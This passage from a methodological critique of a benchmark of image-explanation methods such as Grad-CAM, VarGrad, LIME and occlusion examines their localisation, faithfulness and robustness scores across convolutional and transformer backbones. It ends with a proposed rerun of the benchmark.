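| PVT-v2-B2 | attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention, a cheaper form without softmax | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
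| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's score falls from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51 when the test uses the object's outline instead of a box and the whole map instead of its peak. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance came largely from the boxes. But the switch from the peak to the whole map could also have lowered the score, because a map can peak on the object and still have half of its value outside it.

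*Playing the Network Backward* helps separate the two changes by scoring both the peak and the energy share against exact ImageNet-S outlines. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline in 87% of the 565 test images, while the energy share was 0.66. The images differ from those in the benchmark, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but Grad-CAM seems to find the object more reliably than it traces the object's shape.

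Part of the missing energy also comes from the coarse grid. A square object 96 pixels wide covers 18% of the image and can exactly fill nine cells of a 7 by 7 grid. The best Grad-CAM map the grid allows would have equal values in those cells and zeros elsewhere. Bilinear enlargement spreads some of that value across the object's border, so the map's energy share is 0.84. The limit is lower for an object with an irregular outline.

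### VarGrad and Grad-CAM

Nishankar and colleagues report that VarGrad ties or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones, with three wins and two ties. Two of the wins are on the EfficientViTs, where Grad-CAM fails. On the other six backbones, Grad-CAM averages 0.54 and VarGrad 0.48. So a gradient method can compete under exact masks, but the other gradient methods tested did worse. SmoothGrad, for example, scored between 0.37 and 0.46.

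VarGrad's advantage over SmoothGrad may come from its scale, since variance is measured in squared units. Suppose an object covers 18% of the image, and its pixels each have a value of 2 while all other pixels have a value of 1. The object's energy share is 0.31. Squaring all the values raises that share to 0.47, even though the map still highlights the same pixels.

A few very large values can also determine the share. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected this kind of score and used an equal-area score instead after plain gradient maps came first on ResNet-50, because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum. An equal-area score would also show whether VarGrad's lead over SmoothGrad depends on the size of its values.

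### What absolute values do to gradient maps

Taking absolute values leaves Grad-CAM maps unchanged, but it turns the many negative values in integrated gradients and gradient times input positive. In the background, these values then add to the energy outside the object instead of cancelling nearby positive values.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. In the model, the object covers 18% of the image and has a value of 1 at each pixel, and the background is independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

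| Treatment | Energy share |
|---|---|
| Absolute value of each pixel | 0.22 |
| Positive part of each pixel | 0.36 |
| Signed average over 32-pixel squares, then absolute value | 0.90 |

The first treatment leaves the map barely above the random baseline of 0.18, although the object stands out once neighbouring pixels are averaged. Real gradient maps have structured backgrounds, and their evidence is spread less evenly over the object, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, the benchmark's gradient scores, such as 0.31 for gradient times input on ViT-B/16, may depend more on the sign rule than on where the method finds evidence. Rescoring the signed maps would test this.

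The plain gradient needs a separate check. Nishankar and colleagues define it as an absolute value, so the signed version would be a different method from the one they tested.

### Occlusion is missing from the better test

The exact-mask scores cover four gradient methods and the two CAM methods but omit integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and all the occlusion methods. Nishankar and colleagues cite the computation that occlusion methods require, but they had already made maps with all three for the pointing game. Even if they did not save those maps, their timings imply that remaking them for 1,000 images and eight backbones would take about 29 hours on one graphics processor.

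This gap weakens their conclusion that slow occlusion methods bring little practical benefit. They base the comparison on average pointing scores, which they consider saturated. The timings are also odd, since SmoothGrad averages many gradients yet took 20.9 milliseconds per image, while the plain gradient took 31.9. Sliding-window occlusion, at 11 seconds, was certainly far slower than either, but the smaller differences aren't reliable.

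*Playing the Network Backward* includes LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method that estimates Shapley values for superpixels. On ResNet-50, LIME's energy share was 0.55 and Grad-CAM's was 0.66. On VGG-16 the order reversed, with 0.60 for LIME and 0.56 for Grad-CAM. The study did not include sliding-window occlusion or RISE, so their rank under exact masks remains unknown.

LIME's pointing scores also depend on how the software treats ties. Quantus, which both studies used, counts a hit if any pixel tied for the maximum is on the target. In a LIME map, a superpixel of about 1,000 pixels typically shares the highest value. *Playing the Network Backward* replaced this rule with the probability that a randomly chosen tied pixel is on the target. On ResNet-50, this lowered LIME's score from 0.93 to 0.73 and Grad-CAM's from 0.87 to 0.86. When the paper averaged every map over 16-pixel squares, LIME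 scored 0.84 and Grad-CAM 0.96.

Under the same rule, every uniform map counts as a hit. In a later check by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ produced an undefined or constant map for 78 of 100 images on MaxViT-S. Its pointing score on that backbone was 0.80, so most of its hits could have come from this rule.

### Why faithfulness correlation found nothing

For faithfulness correlation, the software replaces 224 randomly chosen pixels and records the change in the output. After 20 runs, it correlates the output changes with the average map values of the replaced pixels. Nishankar and colleagues' average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a Friedman test showed no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57).

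The paper illustrates the result by comparing the averages with the spread of scores for single images, about 0.23. That spread is close to what 20 runs would produce by chance, but an average over many images is far more precise than a single score. The Friedman test is the proper evidence, and it shows only that the methods had no consistent order across the eight backbones.

The null result may be due to the small number of pixels removed. In a 224 by 224 image, 224 pixels are less than 0.5% of the image, and scattered black dots may affect the output mainly by adding an unfamiliar texture. The number of pixels would not matter in a linear network, where an exact contribution map predicts the effect of removing any set of pixels.

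Absolute values could cause the same result even in a linear network. If four pixels contribute $(2, 1, -1, -2)$ and each run removes one of them, the signed map correlates perfectly with the drops in output, but its absolute values, $(2, 1, 1, 2)$, have zero correlation with them. The same holds on average for larger random sets whenever the contributions are symmetric around zero. A correct integrated-gradients map could therefore score zero, though this can't explain Grad-CAM's low scores.

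Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* prints a warning that taking absolute values may destroy or skew information in a map. It also uses a small network trained on CIFAR-10 to show how much the score depends on its settings. Occlusion ranked first, second, third and fourth three times each across 12 combinations of replacement value, number of pixels and type of correlation.

Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they tested. This limit is necessary and should cover the absolute values as well as the number of pixels and runs.

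### How well rankings transfer

Nishankar and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation of pointing scores for every pair of backbones to measure whether a ranking on one predicts the ranking on another. The mean correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. They describe the transfer as weak and partial, and their discussion concludes generally that rankings do not transfer.

Recomputing the correlations from the printed scores reproduces the 0.35, but the average combines two very different groups.

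| Pairs of backbones | All eleven methods | Without the two CAM methods |
|---|---|---|
| Among the six other than EfficientViT | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Between those six and the two EfficientViTs | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Between the two EfficientViTs | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All pairs | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Rankings fail to transfer mostly because of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on one family of networks. The rankings of the other nine methods transfer moderately well, even though noise in the scores probably lowers the correlations. These are pointing scores measured against boxes, so rankings might transfer differently under exact masks.

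There is good evidence that Grad-CAM performs worse on EfficientViT-B2 than on ResNet-50. Its pointing game score dropped from 0.98 to 0.55 and its energy share from 0.58 to 0.27. EfficientViT-B2 was probably still using the object, because SmoothGrad and sliding-window occlusion scored 0.92 and 0.88 in the pointing game on the same backbone.

The cause is less certain. Nishankar and colleagues attribute it to linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. They found that the strength of the last feature map varied much less across positions in EfficientViT than in Swin-B, with coefficients of variation of 0.29 and 0.56 over 20 images. But both linear-attention backbones come from the same family, and they tried only one layer. Testing another family with linear attention would help separate the effect of the attention from that of the rest of the design. Running HiResCAM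 would test whether Grad-CAM's averaging is responsible.

### One robustness score with two values

Max-Sensitivity measures the largest change in a map when small noise is added to the image, so lower is better. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues report 1.94 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in a later check on 100 images. Grad-CAM ranks ninth of the thirteen methods on that backbone at 1.94, but would rank third at 0.27.

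They attribute the difference between the two runs' Grad-CAM scores on ViT-B/16 to the software and the choice of layer, but they describe both runs as using the same layer, the input normalisation of the last transformer block. If that description is right, the software or the sample of images must explain the difference. The two runs gave similar Grad-CAM scores on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, so the problem seems specific to how the programs handle ViT-B/16.

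Grad-CAM++ was unstable in both runs, with average scores of 17.2 and 18.1 on ViT-B/16. The median in the second run was only 2.0, and a few images with very high scores, including one of 523, pulled up the average. The proposed cause is that Grad-CAM++ divides by a combination of second and third derivatives, which can come close to zero when every position influences every other. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure the denominator.

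The benchmark used three noisy copies per image, whereas Quantus uses 200 by default. The largest of three changes will usually be smaller than the largest of 200, so these scores shouldn't be compared with those from papers that use the default. A median should accompany VarGrad's average of 73.5 on Swin-B, since a few images may account for most of that average.

### Which conclusions survive

| Conclusion | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
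|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM at the last layer fails on the two EfficientViTs | survives | peak and energy share agree |
| A high pointing score against a box does not show precise localisation | survives | random points score 0.61 |
| Faithfulness correlation does not rank these methods at these settings | survives | no consistent order across backbones |
| Grad-CAM++ is unstable on ViT-B/16 | survives | two programs agree |
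| Rankings in general do not transfer from convolutional networks to transformers | does not survive | correlation of 0.60 without the CAM methods |
| Grad-CAM is unstable on ViT-B/16 | does not survive as stated | 1.94 in one run, 0.27 in another |
| Sparseness shows which explanation is better | does not survive; the researchers reject this reading too | coarse maps can score as sparser |
| Gradient methods other than VarGrad localise worse than Grad-CAM | needs a rerun | absolute values may add background energy |
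| Occlusion methods do not justify their cost | needs a rerun | no exact-mask scores |
| Faithfulness Estimate, which removes 448 pixels per step, separates the methods | needs a rerun | corrected p = 0.055 |

### The rerun

A rerun can keep the eight backbones and the 1,000 images, and should change the following:

1. Confirm the number of images behind every score, and state whether the maps explain logits or probabilities.
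2. Save the signed maps before any rescaling. Score them signed, with the positive part and with absolute values, after subtracting the average output from RISE.
3. Compute energy share and the pointing game against exact outlines for all methods, counting ties fractionally. Keep the boxes as a second target, so that the effect of the outline is separate from that of the score.
4. Repeat the localisation tests after averaging every map to 7 by 7, and again with gradient and occlusion methods applied at the CAM layer.
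5. Add a centred blob and a smoothed random map. The blob matters most for the boxes, which are usually near the middle of the image.
6. Replace the 224 scattered pixels with 32-pixel squares, use several replacement values, and test signed as well as absolute maps.
7. Run Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with both programs on the same images and at the same layer, then change the layer. Report medians and count undefined maps.

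The robustness test needs a limit on its running time. At 11 seconds per map, sliding-window occlusion would take about 25 days for each backbone with 1,000 images and 200 noisy copies of each. Using 200 images and 20 copies of each would reduce that to about 12 hours. Every method should get the same number of images and copies.

The rerun would still cover only photographs from ImageNet. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP (a model that matches images with text) and included ten medical datasets. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on medical images would be especially useful where the evidence is smaller than a cell of the CAM grid.
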